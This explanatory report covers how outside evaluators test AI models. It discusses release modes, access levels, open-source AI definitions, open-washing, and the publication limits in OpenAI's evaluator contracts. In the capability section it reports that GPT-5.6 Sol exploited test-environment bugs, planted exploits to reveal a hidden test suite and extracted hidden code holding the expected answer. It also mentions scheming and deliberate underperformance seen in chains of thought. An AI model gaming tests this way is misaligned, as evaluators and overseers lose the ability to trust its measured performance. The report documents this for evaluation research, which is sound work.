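# How outside researchers publish evaluations of AI models, from unreleased models to downloadable ones

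## What do outside researchers test, and how are AI models released?

Companies that build large AI models test them and usually publish a system card at release, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. External evaluators at universities, nonprofits, security firms and government institutes test the same models, and some study a model's effects on the world rather than the model itself. Governments, customers and other scientists want these outside results because a developer has a stake in the results of its own tests.

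How a developer makes a model available largely determines how much outside evaluators can publish and how far others can check their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and that their institutions must be able to keep the work going. Evaluators can be free to publish without meeting either of these conditions. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, for instance, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and its staff co-authored the report, but Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running the models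 itself.

### Three kinds of result

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that specialises in such tests, published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and measures each task's length by how long people took to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

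That number depends on METR's decision to count some runs as failures because the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

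A controllability evaluation tests whether a model follows instructions, keeps within set limits and can be corrected. METR designed the GPT-5.6 Sol exercise to measure capability, but the disallowed behaviour it recorded is in effect evidence about controllability. On one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same agent software, but cautioned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change the rate.

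Usage of "controllability" varies. METR's own terms are "propensities" and "alignment". *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "controllability" to mean the control that users gain when they run a model on their own hardware. That control comes from the hosting arrangement and implies nothing about how the model behaves.

A downstream impact is an effect of a model on people, work or institutions once it is in use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one such effect, how much AI speeds up AI research inside the company Anthropic. The headline estimate was that AI may be speeding up this research by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Readers can do little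 to check the estimate because Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

### From internal models to downloadable ones

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can use the model without the developer's help. The most important question about a release is therefore whether the weights leave the developer's computers, though there are many possible arrangements in both cases.

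The idea of treating release as a scale comes from Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Greater openness makes audits and community research easier but risks harder to control. In Solaiman's framework, developers can also combine several of these levels with gating, which means selecting who may use a system. Evaluators need finer divisions at the closed end of the scale, where permission to test a model depends on contracts.

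At the closed end, a model stays inside the company. Solaiman's examples were Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, both publicly known but closed to outside study. Outsiders can examine an internal model only by invitation, and their access has been limited. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems; METR piloted the first "embedded" assessment in March 2026.

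With early access under contract, the developer lets selected evaluators test a model before release, often with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that limits what they may reveal. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that may differ from the one the public later gets. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it could query the model and see its reasoning for 10 business days. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and had an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. In November 2026, METR (2026) published observations dating from September 23 about an early snapshot of the following version.

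In a restricted release, the developer lets chosen organisations use the model for their own work. For example, Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme it ran with the US government.

A public API opens the model to far more people. An API, or application programming interface, lets a user's software send requests to the provider's computers and receive the model's answers. Users never hold a copy of the model. Some APIs also let users fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. The provider can track activity, limit the number of requests and revoke access. Researchers can do less at Solaiman's "hosted" level, such as a chat website, where they can usually only type an input and read the output.

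Once a provider releases a model's weights for download, it can no longer control how people use the model. Anyone can copy, study and alter the files, and disable safety controls such as content filters. Meta's OPT-175B was an early downloadable model. The models that outsiders can examine most freely are usually slightly less capable than the best closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a UK government institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

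In the most open releases, a developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights. Solaiman's examples include BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers built openly, and GPT-J, whose developers also published its training data. People disagree about whether a model released with less than this should be called "open source AI".

Solaiman returned to the subject with a larger group in 2025. *Beyond Release* distinguishes availability from access. A component is available once the developer has released it. Whether people can use it depends on what the paper calls resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and interfaces that make it workable) and utility (qualities such as the languages a model handles). The paper's example is Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B. Running it at reduced numerical precision took at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors at about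 $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running it at its original precision took about $300,000. At the time, Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for its closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a small university group, the closed model could well have been more accessible, at least for tests that need only questions and answers.

### How far inside the model an evaluator can see

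Evaluators describe the depth of their access in terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. White-box access covers the whole system: the weights, the activations (the internal signals that a given input produces), the gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune. The paper adds its own category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

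Each increase in access makes new methods possible. With black-box access, an evaluator can run test sets and write attacks by hand. Gradients allow a program to search for attacks far more efficiently, and fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompting does not. Black-box testers also cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it, so they may not know which one caused a refusal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still defends black-box access as the minimum necessary for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works whatever the system's internal design. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who object to stopping at black-box access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records academic agreement that deeper access permits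 more scrutiny. It also notes a gap between the secure access arrangements that are possible and those that companies have put in place.

A downloadable model gives white-box access to everyone who can afford to run it, but not necessarily outside-the-box access, because the developer may keep the training data secret. For closed models, researchers and developers negotiate the depth of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to make these negotiations clearer. It tied the levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

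Access Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal information, but it still gives the evaluator much more than an ordinary customer gets. The evaluator can query several checkpoints, switch off the safety filters and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. The evaluator also gets a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, which shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The developer supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and a list of safeguards, and allows at least 20 business days. Access Level 2 adds output probabilities, control over how the model selects words, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. At Access Level 3, the evaluator also sees activations and gradients, reads full internal reports and transcripts, and has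 more than 20 business days.

In practice, evaluators have had less access than even the lowest level calls for. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside bodies had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, half the proposed minimum. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", to protect intellectual property such as training data and weights.

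Papers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as close to white-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals.

### Four limits on publication

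Permission is one of four things that limit what outside researchers publish. For a model under early access, it depends on the contract. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), there is little consensus on how evaluators should disclose the results of external assessments.

Access also limits what an evaluator can observe, and therefore what they can conclude. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a commercial chat system may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools to its language model. A tester who sees only the final text can describe the product's behaviour but cannot safely attribute it to the model.

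Tests can also be hard to repeat. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers. Researchers ran it on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that performance shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun that part of the experiment.

The last limit on what evaluators publish is the risk of harm, which applies even to those who have signed no agreement. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed test transcripts might reveal hazardous information about specific pathogens or about weaknesses in a model's safeguards. But a sceptical reader would need those transcripts to check the result.

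| Limit | API-served model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher may say | Terms of service apply, plus any NDA for early access | The licence applies |
| What the researcher could observe | Outputs, sometimes probabilities; prompts and filters may stay hidden | Weights and internal activity; training data may stay secret |
| Whether others can repeat it | Only while the provider keeps the same version running | Yes, with the same files and settings and enough hardware |
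| Whether details could cause harm | The provider can respond by blocking a published attack | Nobody can repair the copies already in circulation |

A single model, open or closed, can be released in more than one way. DeepSeek v3 is both downloadable and available through a paid API. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are closed, describes the two as configurations of one model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the same of their successors. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Someone who tests Fable's hacking ability will partly be measuring its safeguards, while an approved organisation running the same test on Mythos will come closer to measuring the model itself, so the two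 could correctly publish quite different scores for the same weights. Some outside testing also happens before release. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 weeks before either 5.2 configuration went on sale.

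## What makes an AI system open?

In software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains a definition and approves the licences that satisfy it. Anyone may use, study, modify and share an open source program, and its developers must publish the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. AI developers use the term for very different releases, from a file of weights with a list of forbidden uses to a nearly complete record of how they built a model. An evaluator can check far more with such a record than with the weights alone. Several groups have tried to define which releases should count as open.

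### Why the software definition does not carry over

Someone with the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can read it, change it and reliably rebuild the program. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* about AI contrasts this with a language model, whose behaviour comes from its weights. Developers write the training code, but the training run derives the weights from a huge body of data. Reading the code does not reveal what the model will do, and even the developers may struggle to repeat the training. Developers can also publish the weights, the code or the data and keep the rest secret.

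Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, ask which component of an AI system corresponds to source code. It could be the training data, since the weights come from it, or the weights, since people who adapt a model usually start from them and train them further. The choice has practical consequences. If some of the training data proves fraudulent, or someone withdraws consent to its use, the developer has to retrain the model because there is no simple way to remove that data from the weights.

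Software licences fit AI models badly too. Weights are data, and *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) argues that open-data licences suit them better than software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Most permissive software licences do not mention data, so the right to alter and pass on weights under them is legally unclear and untested in court. Many developers state no terms at all. The paper cites a finding that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face had no licence.

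Developers have released some parts of their systems more often than others. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) examined 40 influential language models from 2019 to 2023. Weights were about as often open as closed, and so was inference code, which runs a finished model. Developers mostly withheld their training data. They also mostly withheld the code and data from their safety evaluations, which outsiders would need to check the developers' safety claims.

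### Which parts a developer must release

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after two years of work. The Open Source Initiative kept the four freedoms of software: people must be able to use a system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide what the definition calls the "preferred form to make modifications". For machine learning this has three elements:

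- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, under terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data;
- "data information", detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The same rule applies to parts of a system. A developer who advertises "open source weights" must also supply the code and data information behind them, so weights released alone do not qualify under any licence. The definition does not settle whether copyright covers weights, but developers must state explicitly that everyone may use them.

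Developers can provide data information without sharing all their training data. The Initiative sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and redistribute. For data that the public can view online or that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee, they must list what they used and where to get it. For data they cannot share, such as medical records, they must describe in detail where it came from, how they selected and labelled it, and what it contains.

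White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework distinguishes completeness from openness, which people often confuse. Completeness is how much of the material behind a model the developer has released. Openness is whether the licence on each item lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it without restriction. BLOOM and GPT-J are both at the open end of Solaiman's scale of release modes, but only GPT-J is open under the Model Openness Framework. GPT-J has an Apache 2.0 licence, while BLOOM is "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it.

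LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI arm, turned the framework into a set of requirements in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). The specification has three classes, and each includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | Components added | Count |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Final parameters, architecture, evaluation results, technical report, data card, model card; sample outputs are optional | 7 |
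| II, Open Tooling | Evaluation data, evaluation code, inference code, code for training and testing, libraries and tools | 5 |
| I, Open Science | Training datasets, code that prepared them, intermediate parameters, research paper; metadata is optional | 5 |

A model card is a short document on a model's uses, tests and risks, and a data card summarises a dataset. There are 17 components in total, though White and colleagues sometimes give the number as 16, apparently because their table of licences puts final and intermediate parameters in one row.

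A release earns the highest class for which every required component is present under an open licence. A component with a restrictive licence counts as missing, and if Class III requires that component, the release gets no class. Class I makes an exception for training datasets, which the developer must provide but may release under any licence, or none. An evaluator can therefore read the data behind a Class I model but may not be free to republish it.

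Neither body inspects models. Developers classify their own releases under the Model Openness Framework using an online tool, and other people can dispute the result. The Open Source Initiative reviews legal documents but does not certify AI systems.

The two standards overlap, but each has requirements the other lacks. The Open Source Initiative based its checklist on the framework's components and describes its own requirements as a bar across the three classes, but they don't match any one class. The Initiative requires training code, which the framework requires only for Classes II and I, and preprocessing code, which the framework requires only for Class I. But the Initiative makes evaluation results and the model card optional, while Class III requires both. A developer who published everything the Initiative requires but no evaluation results would have an open source AI system that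 didn't qualify for any class. A medical model with well-described but private training data could also satisfy the Initiative but could not reach Class I.

### Openness without a pass mark

Some researchers have tried to describe openness rather than set a threshold for it. In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, universities and nonprofits for the Columbia Convening. Basdevant and colleagues wrote up the resulting framework and deliberately left out any list of requirements. Their contributors included people from Meta, the Open Source Initiative and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. These organisations release models on very different terms, which may help explain the omission.

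The Columbia framework divides an AI system into layers. The model is in the middle and consists of datasets, code and weights. A developer might release only some parts of each, such as the final weights but not the intermediate checkpoints, or the pre-training data but not the human preference data used later. The product layer is above the model and includes the system prompts, output settings and user interface. The layer below the model contains the chips and supporting software. Documentation, safeguards and licensing are attributes that can apply to any part of the system.

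The product layer is the most useful addition for an evaluator. A developer could publish every component in the Model Openness Framework and still run a chat service whose behaviour outsiders could not fully explain, because the hidden instructions and filters that Michaelov and colleagues warned about are part of the service. Evaluators could use the Columbia map to record which layers they tested.

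For *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) collected 224,123 article abstracts from many disciplines, all using the word "open" or "openness". They sorted the abstracts into 80 topics with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by vocabulary. From these topics they identified 98 concepts of openness and gathered at least five formal definitions of each. The concepts include open surgery, open markets and open-angle glaucoma, so the 98 are not rival definitions of open AI.

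Paris and colleagues grouped the concepts under three themes. Interactivity covers exchange between the inside and outside of something, as when people can access, inspect, reuse or jointly build it. Freedom means fewer obstacles, rules and constraints. Inclusiveness concerns fairness, diversity and how power is distributed. The researchers found that people discussing open AI focus on access, inspection and reuse, and usually treat fairness and diversity as benefits they hope for rather than part of the definition.

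They also found three ways of defining openness: by a thing's properties, by the actions it allows, and by the effects people want from it. They classify both the Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework as definitions by action, and see two weaknesses in that approach. Most people could not study an AI system even if they had every file, and permission to inspect a model does not ensure that anyone audits it. They propose specifying properties, actions and effects together.

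The criticism fits the Initiative's four freedoms better than it fits the framework, which consists largely of items whose presence anyone can check. Paris and colleagues' own example of a verifiable property is the presence of a model card, which Class III requires. Defining openness by effects also has a drawback. If a model had to undergo an audit to count as open, its status would depend on whether outsiders had the time and money to audit it, which the developer does not control.

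### Three releases compared

Releases differ in what developers publish and on what terms. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 under its own licence, which includes commercial restrictions, according to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion run by EOLE, a European forum on open source law. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and described its training methods, but did not disclose the training data. Ai2 publishes the weights, data and code of its OLMo models.

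| Definition | Muse Spark Open | DeepSeek R1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Not open source: the licence restricts use | Not open source: too little data information | Open source |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Class III | Class I, if the release includes intermediate checkpoints and logs |
| Columbia framework | Weights available, licence restricted | Weights available, data closed | Weights, code and data available |
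| Paris and colleagues' themes | Access, with limited freedom | Access and freedom to reuse, with limited inspection | Access, freedom and much deeper inspection |

Muse Spark Open does not qualify as open because its commercial restriction conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose and stops its weights from counting toward Class III. Meta's earlier Llama 2 also failed when the Open Source Initiative's volunteers tested a draft of the definition. Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed the same test because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

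OLMo passed, along with Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. The Initiative called these results a learning exercise rather than a certification. They cover an early version of OLMo, so each later version needs its own check. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Ai2's models as fully open source and notes that Ai2 also publishes evaluation frameworks.

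Smith and colleagues report a Class III rating, officially named "Open Model", for DeepSeek R1, but the model does not meet the Open Source AI Definition. Class III requires a technical report, evaluation results and both kinds of card, so a repository with only weights and a licence would not qualify. Many downloadable models fall between the two standards. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, note that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. That licence meets one condition for open source status, but OpenAI would still have to supply the training code and data information.

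### The dispute over training data

The relationship between weights and data was the most discussed subject in the Initiative's consultation. The Initiative decided not to require full datasets, largely for legal reasons. Many legal systems let developers train on material they may not redistribute. All Things Open, an open source conference and website, gives the example of the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, which permit training on copyrighted works but not sharing them. Privacy law protects medical records, and much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections. The meaning of "public domain" also varies by country, so a developer who may lawfully use a text cannot always promise that someone abroad may do the same. The Initiative argues that requiring every training file would confine open source AI to a tiny niche limited to open data, while proprietary developers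 trained on everything else.

The Initiative also denies that data is the AI equivalent of source code. Volunteers in the consultation judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a system than the data itself. The software definition makes it possible for outsiders to reproduce a program exactly but has never required that they be able to, and the Initiative says that data information does the same for AI.

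Critics objected immediately. BigDATAwire (2024), a trade publication, reported on the day of release that the lack of a data requirement left a gap someone would eventually have to fill. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) sets out the technical objection that specialists cannot reproduce, analyse or modify a model's behaviour without the other components that shaped it, including the training and evaluation datasets. Smith and colleagues report a further argument, that data works like source code because the weights encode its statistical properties. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open models are, holds that open source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data.

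Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between modifying a model and studying it. The Initiative has a good case on modification, since anyone with the weights and suitable code can train a model further without the original data. Its case is weaker on study, another of its four freedoms, because it accepts that training data is important for studying these systems and that freely shareable data gives users the best way to study them.

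Evaluators mostly want to study AI systems. To find out whether a model's training text included the questions in a test, for instance, they need to search that text, and a description of it is a poor substitute. A "substantially equivalent system" doesn't solve the problem either. The Initiative suggests that a hospital could use the data information to build a matching dataset from its own patients' records. The hospital would then have a similar model, but testing it would not verify claims about the original.

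A strict data requirement could also leave evaluators with less to examine. It would deny the open source label to a medical model trained on private records, even if its developer had published the code, the weights and a full description of the records. The developer would then have less reason to publish any of that material.

On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary that gives each of the two positions its own name. The G7 had prepared it in a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative (2026). Its most open category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the full training data along with the weights and code. EOLE reports that in the category called open source AI, developers may withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must provide information about what is missing. The G7 encourages its members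 to use these terms but does not require them to.

Sources disagree about how well the Open Source AI Definition has been received. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from an organisation for the British open technology sector, states that the definition did not gain support and that measuring openness component by component is probably the better approach. Smith and colleagues call the definition an influential reference point. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends the Model Openness Framework as the standard for judging the openness of AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods. No AI system had received that recognition by the time of the report.

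### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a developer advertises a system as open but withholds what outsiders need to examine or reuse it. Linåker and colleagues quote the researchers David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who observed that people apply the same words to systems with "minimal transparency or reusability" and to systems with a great deal of both. Developers can benefit from the "open" label, which Smith and colleagues write can influence policymakers, regulators and customers.

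In July 2023, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, launched a public table comparing the openness of chat models. It soon covered more than 50 systems from over 25 providers (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). Its successor is the European Open Source AI Index. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) describes their method, which breaks a system into components and gives each one 1 point if it is open, 0.5 if it is partially open and 0 if it is closed. The total determines the system's rank. *MusGO* (2025) is a related framework for AI systems that generate music.

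In August 2025 the European Open Source AI Index found nothing open about Lumo, an AI assistant that the Swiss company Proton calls open source, and ranked it below every other assistant it had assessed. It also described DeepSeek as an open-weight model at best and named OLMo as the leader at the time. The Index traces open-washing of language models back to Google's BERT in 2018. In December 2025 it judged that the large Mistral 3 models from the French company Mistral had not set a new standard for openness.

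A total score can hide what a particular reader needs to know. Two models may have equal totals even though their developers released quite different things, and extra points for documentation do not help an evaluator who needs the training data. White and colleagues similarly prefer classes to a calculated index because a class guarantees certain components. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, reports a model's availability separately from its transparency.

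Developers sometimes mislabel a model without meaning to deceive. White and colleagues attribute part of the problem to developers who do not realise that open source licences were meant for conventional software. Some restrictions are also meant to protect people, such as the bans on certain harmful uses in the Responsible AI Licences. Paris and colleagues point out that the lack of an agreed definition makes it harder to say which releases are open-washed. The accusation is strongest against a product like Lumo, which met nobody's definition, and weaker against a developer who publishes weights under a permissive licence and calls them "open", since they might qualify under the Model Openness Framework.

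Labels can also mislead evaluators about what they are legally allowed to do. White and colleagues found that people sometimes fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and post the result under Apache 2.0, which the original terms do not allow. An evaluator who reads only the new licence could miss restrictions that still apply.

### What the definitions give an evaluator

The Open Source AI Definition mainly helps evaluators by letting anyone test a compliant system for any purpose without asking the developer. It helps much less with checking the developer's own results, because its checklist makes evaluation data, code and results all optional. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate discussion.

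The Model Openness Framework has much stronger requirements for evaluation. From Class III upward, developers must report their evaluation results, name the version of any standard test and release the raw outputs. Class II also requires the evaluation code and data, and enough inference code to replicate the benchmark results. Developers may leave out a widely available benchmark if they identify it precisely. An outsider with enough computing power should then be able to rerun the developer's tests and compare the scores. White and colleagues acknowledge that Class III alone does not provide enough to confirm all of a developer's claims.

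The Columbia framework lists evaluation datasets and evaluation code among the parts of a model, but has no separate entry for results. Basdevant and colleagues leave to later work the question of which components are the minimum for reproducing a model and which are the minimum for replicating an evaluation. Replicating an evaluation probably takes far fewer. A researcher needs the same weights, test, prompts and settings to repeat a capability test, while rebuilding the model also requires the training data and code, and a great deal of computing power. Researchers can therefore run a repeatable capability test on DeepSeek R1 even though it fails the Open Source AI Definition.

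A high class is also weak evidence that a model is safe. The framework lets developers choose what to test, so a developer who tested only accuracy and speed could reach Class I without publishing any results on dangerous capabilities or controllability.

The disclosure rules could even count against a developer who tests for such dangers. The specification requires anyone who builds a custom benchmark to release it in full, and it states no exception for hazardous material. Read strictly, it would require a developer who wrote a private set of questions about biological weapons to publish them to qualify even for Class III.

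## What can be published about a model the public cannot yet use?

An outsider who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer can attach conditions to it. The most important condition is usually a contract that sets what the evaluator may publish, when, and with whose permission. OpenAI has published parts of its contracts, and METR's reports include notes on the terms it worked under. These documents show that developers have kept a good deal of control over what evaluators publish, though some gave up part of that control during 2026.

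### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with evaluators at the end of *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. It calls them illustrative, and they do not form a single contract. Two use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator. The third uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement. An evaluator may have agreed to one of these clauses without the others.

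The publication clause lets evaluators use their own findings in noncommercial research and academic publications. They must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and they must send the text to OpenAI for review and written approval before they publish anything. Confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and whatever the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model, or an individual version or snapshot of one, counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date.

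The confidentiality clause is broader and covers anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research while doing the work, everything the evaluator produces, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator who signed it could not have published the contract, and the wording is public only because OpenAI chose to release it. The clause exempts information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that a third party was entitled to pass on.

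The exemption clause releases some information from confidentiality. Most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A noncommercial research publication may include anything OpenAI has approved in writing. It may also include, without approval, results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The clause expressly excludes results from any other version. Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

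The excerpts don't state the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval or how soon it must reply. In the accompanying text, OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published afterwards. But the publication clause as worded lets OpenAI withhold approval for any reason, which is more power than those purposes require.

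### Three findings under three clauses

If an evaluator tests an early checkpoint before launch and finds a hazardous capability, all three clauses bar the evaluator from publishing the finding without OpenAI's permission. The exemption clause would allow publication after two years if the finding was not a trade secret, but that is a long delay for a finding about an AI model.

Once OpenAI launches the model, what an evaluator can publish depends on the clause. Under the publication clause, the result is no longer confidential if OpenAI released the same version the evaluator tested, but the evaluator still needs approval for the text. Under the confidentiality clause, the finding stays secret even after the launch because it is the evaluator's work product. An evaluator who signed the exemption clause can publish the result in a noncommercial paper without asking permission.

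What an evaluator can publish after launch depends largely on the word "version". If OpenAI kept training the model after the test, the tested checkpoint differs from the product, and the launch does not free the evaluator to publish the checkpoint's results under any of the clauses. The evaluator could run the test again on the public model, but if the score changed, they could not tell readers that an earlier version had done better or worse. The same problem is permanent for helpful-only models, which OpenAI gives to some evaluators but does not offer to the public. The most informative results about dangerous capabilities may therefore need OpenAI's approval long after launch.

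A conclusion about risk can also rest on private answers. OpenAI might tell an evaluator how it monitors the AI agents its staff use, and the evaluator might conclude that the monitoring is too weak. The confidentiality clause covers both the answers and the conclusion, and the publication clause requires approval even if the text doesn't quote the answers. General availability does not bring the answers under the exemption clause, because they came from OpenAI's staff and not from a released model. It is less clear how that clause treats a one-sentence conclusion that reveals none of the answers and arguably discloses nothing confidential.

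| Clause | Result from an unreleased checkpoint | Same result after OpenAI launches that version | Risk conclusion based on private answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication clause | Needs permission and approval | No longer confidential, but still needs approval | Needs approval |
| Confidentiality clause | Confidential | Still confidential | Confidential |
| Exemption clause | Confidential for at least two years unless OpenAI approves | Free to publish in noncommercial research | Answers confidential for at least two years unless OpenAI approves; a bare conclusion is unclear |

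Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if someone trained them further for harmful purposes. Few organisations outside the large developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, and METR published its own account in October 2025. Readers could see where OpenAI and the assessors had differed, which they rarely can when a developer approves a finished report. However, the assessors had no measurements of their own to publish.

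### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same day OpenAI released the contract excerpts. In a note at the top, METR says that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

OpenAI had also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed what had been removed from a METR report, apparently that one. The list included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Still, the reasoning extracts were probably a real loss to readers. OpenAI itself says that reading the chain of thought let assessors identify cases of scheming or deliberate underperformance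 that they might otherwise have missed. Without the extracts, readers have to accept the evaluator's interpretation of them.

The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had the same approval requirement, but this time METR described its limits more fully in a footnote. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was to check for confidential material, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It could also freely publish any parts of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

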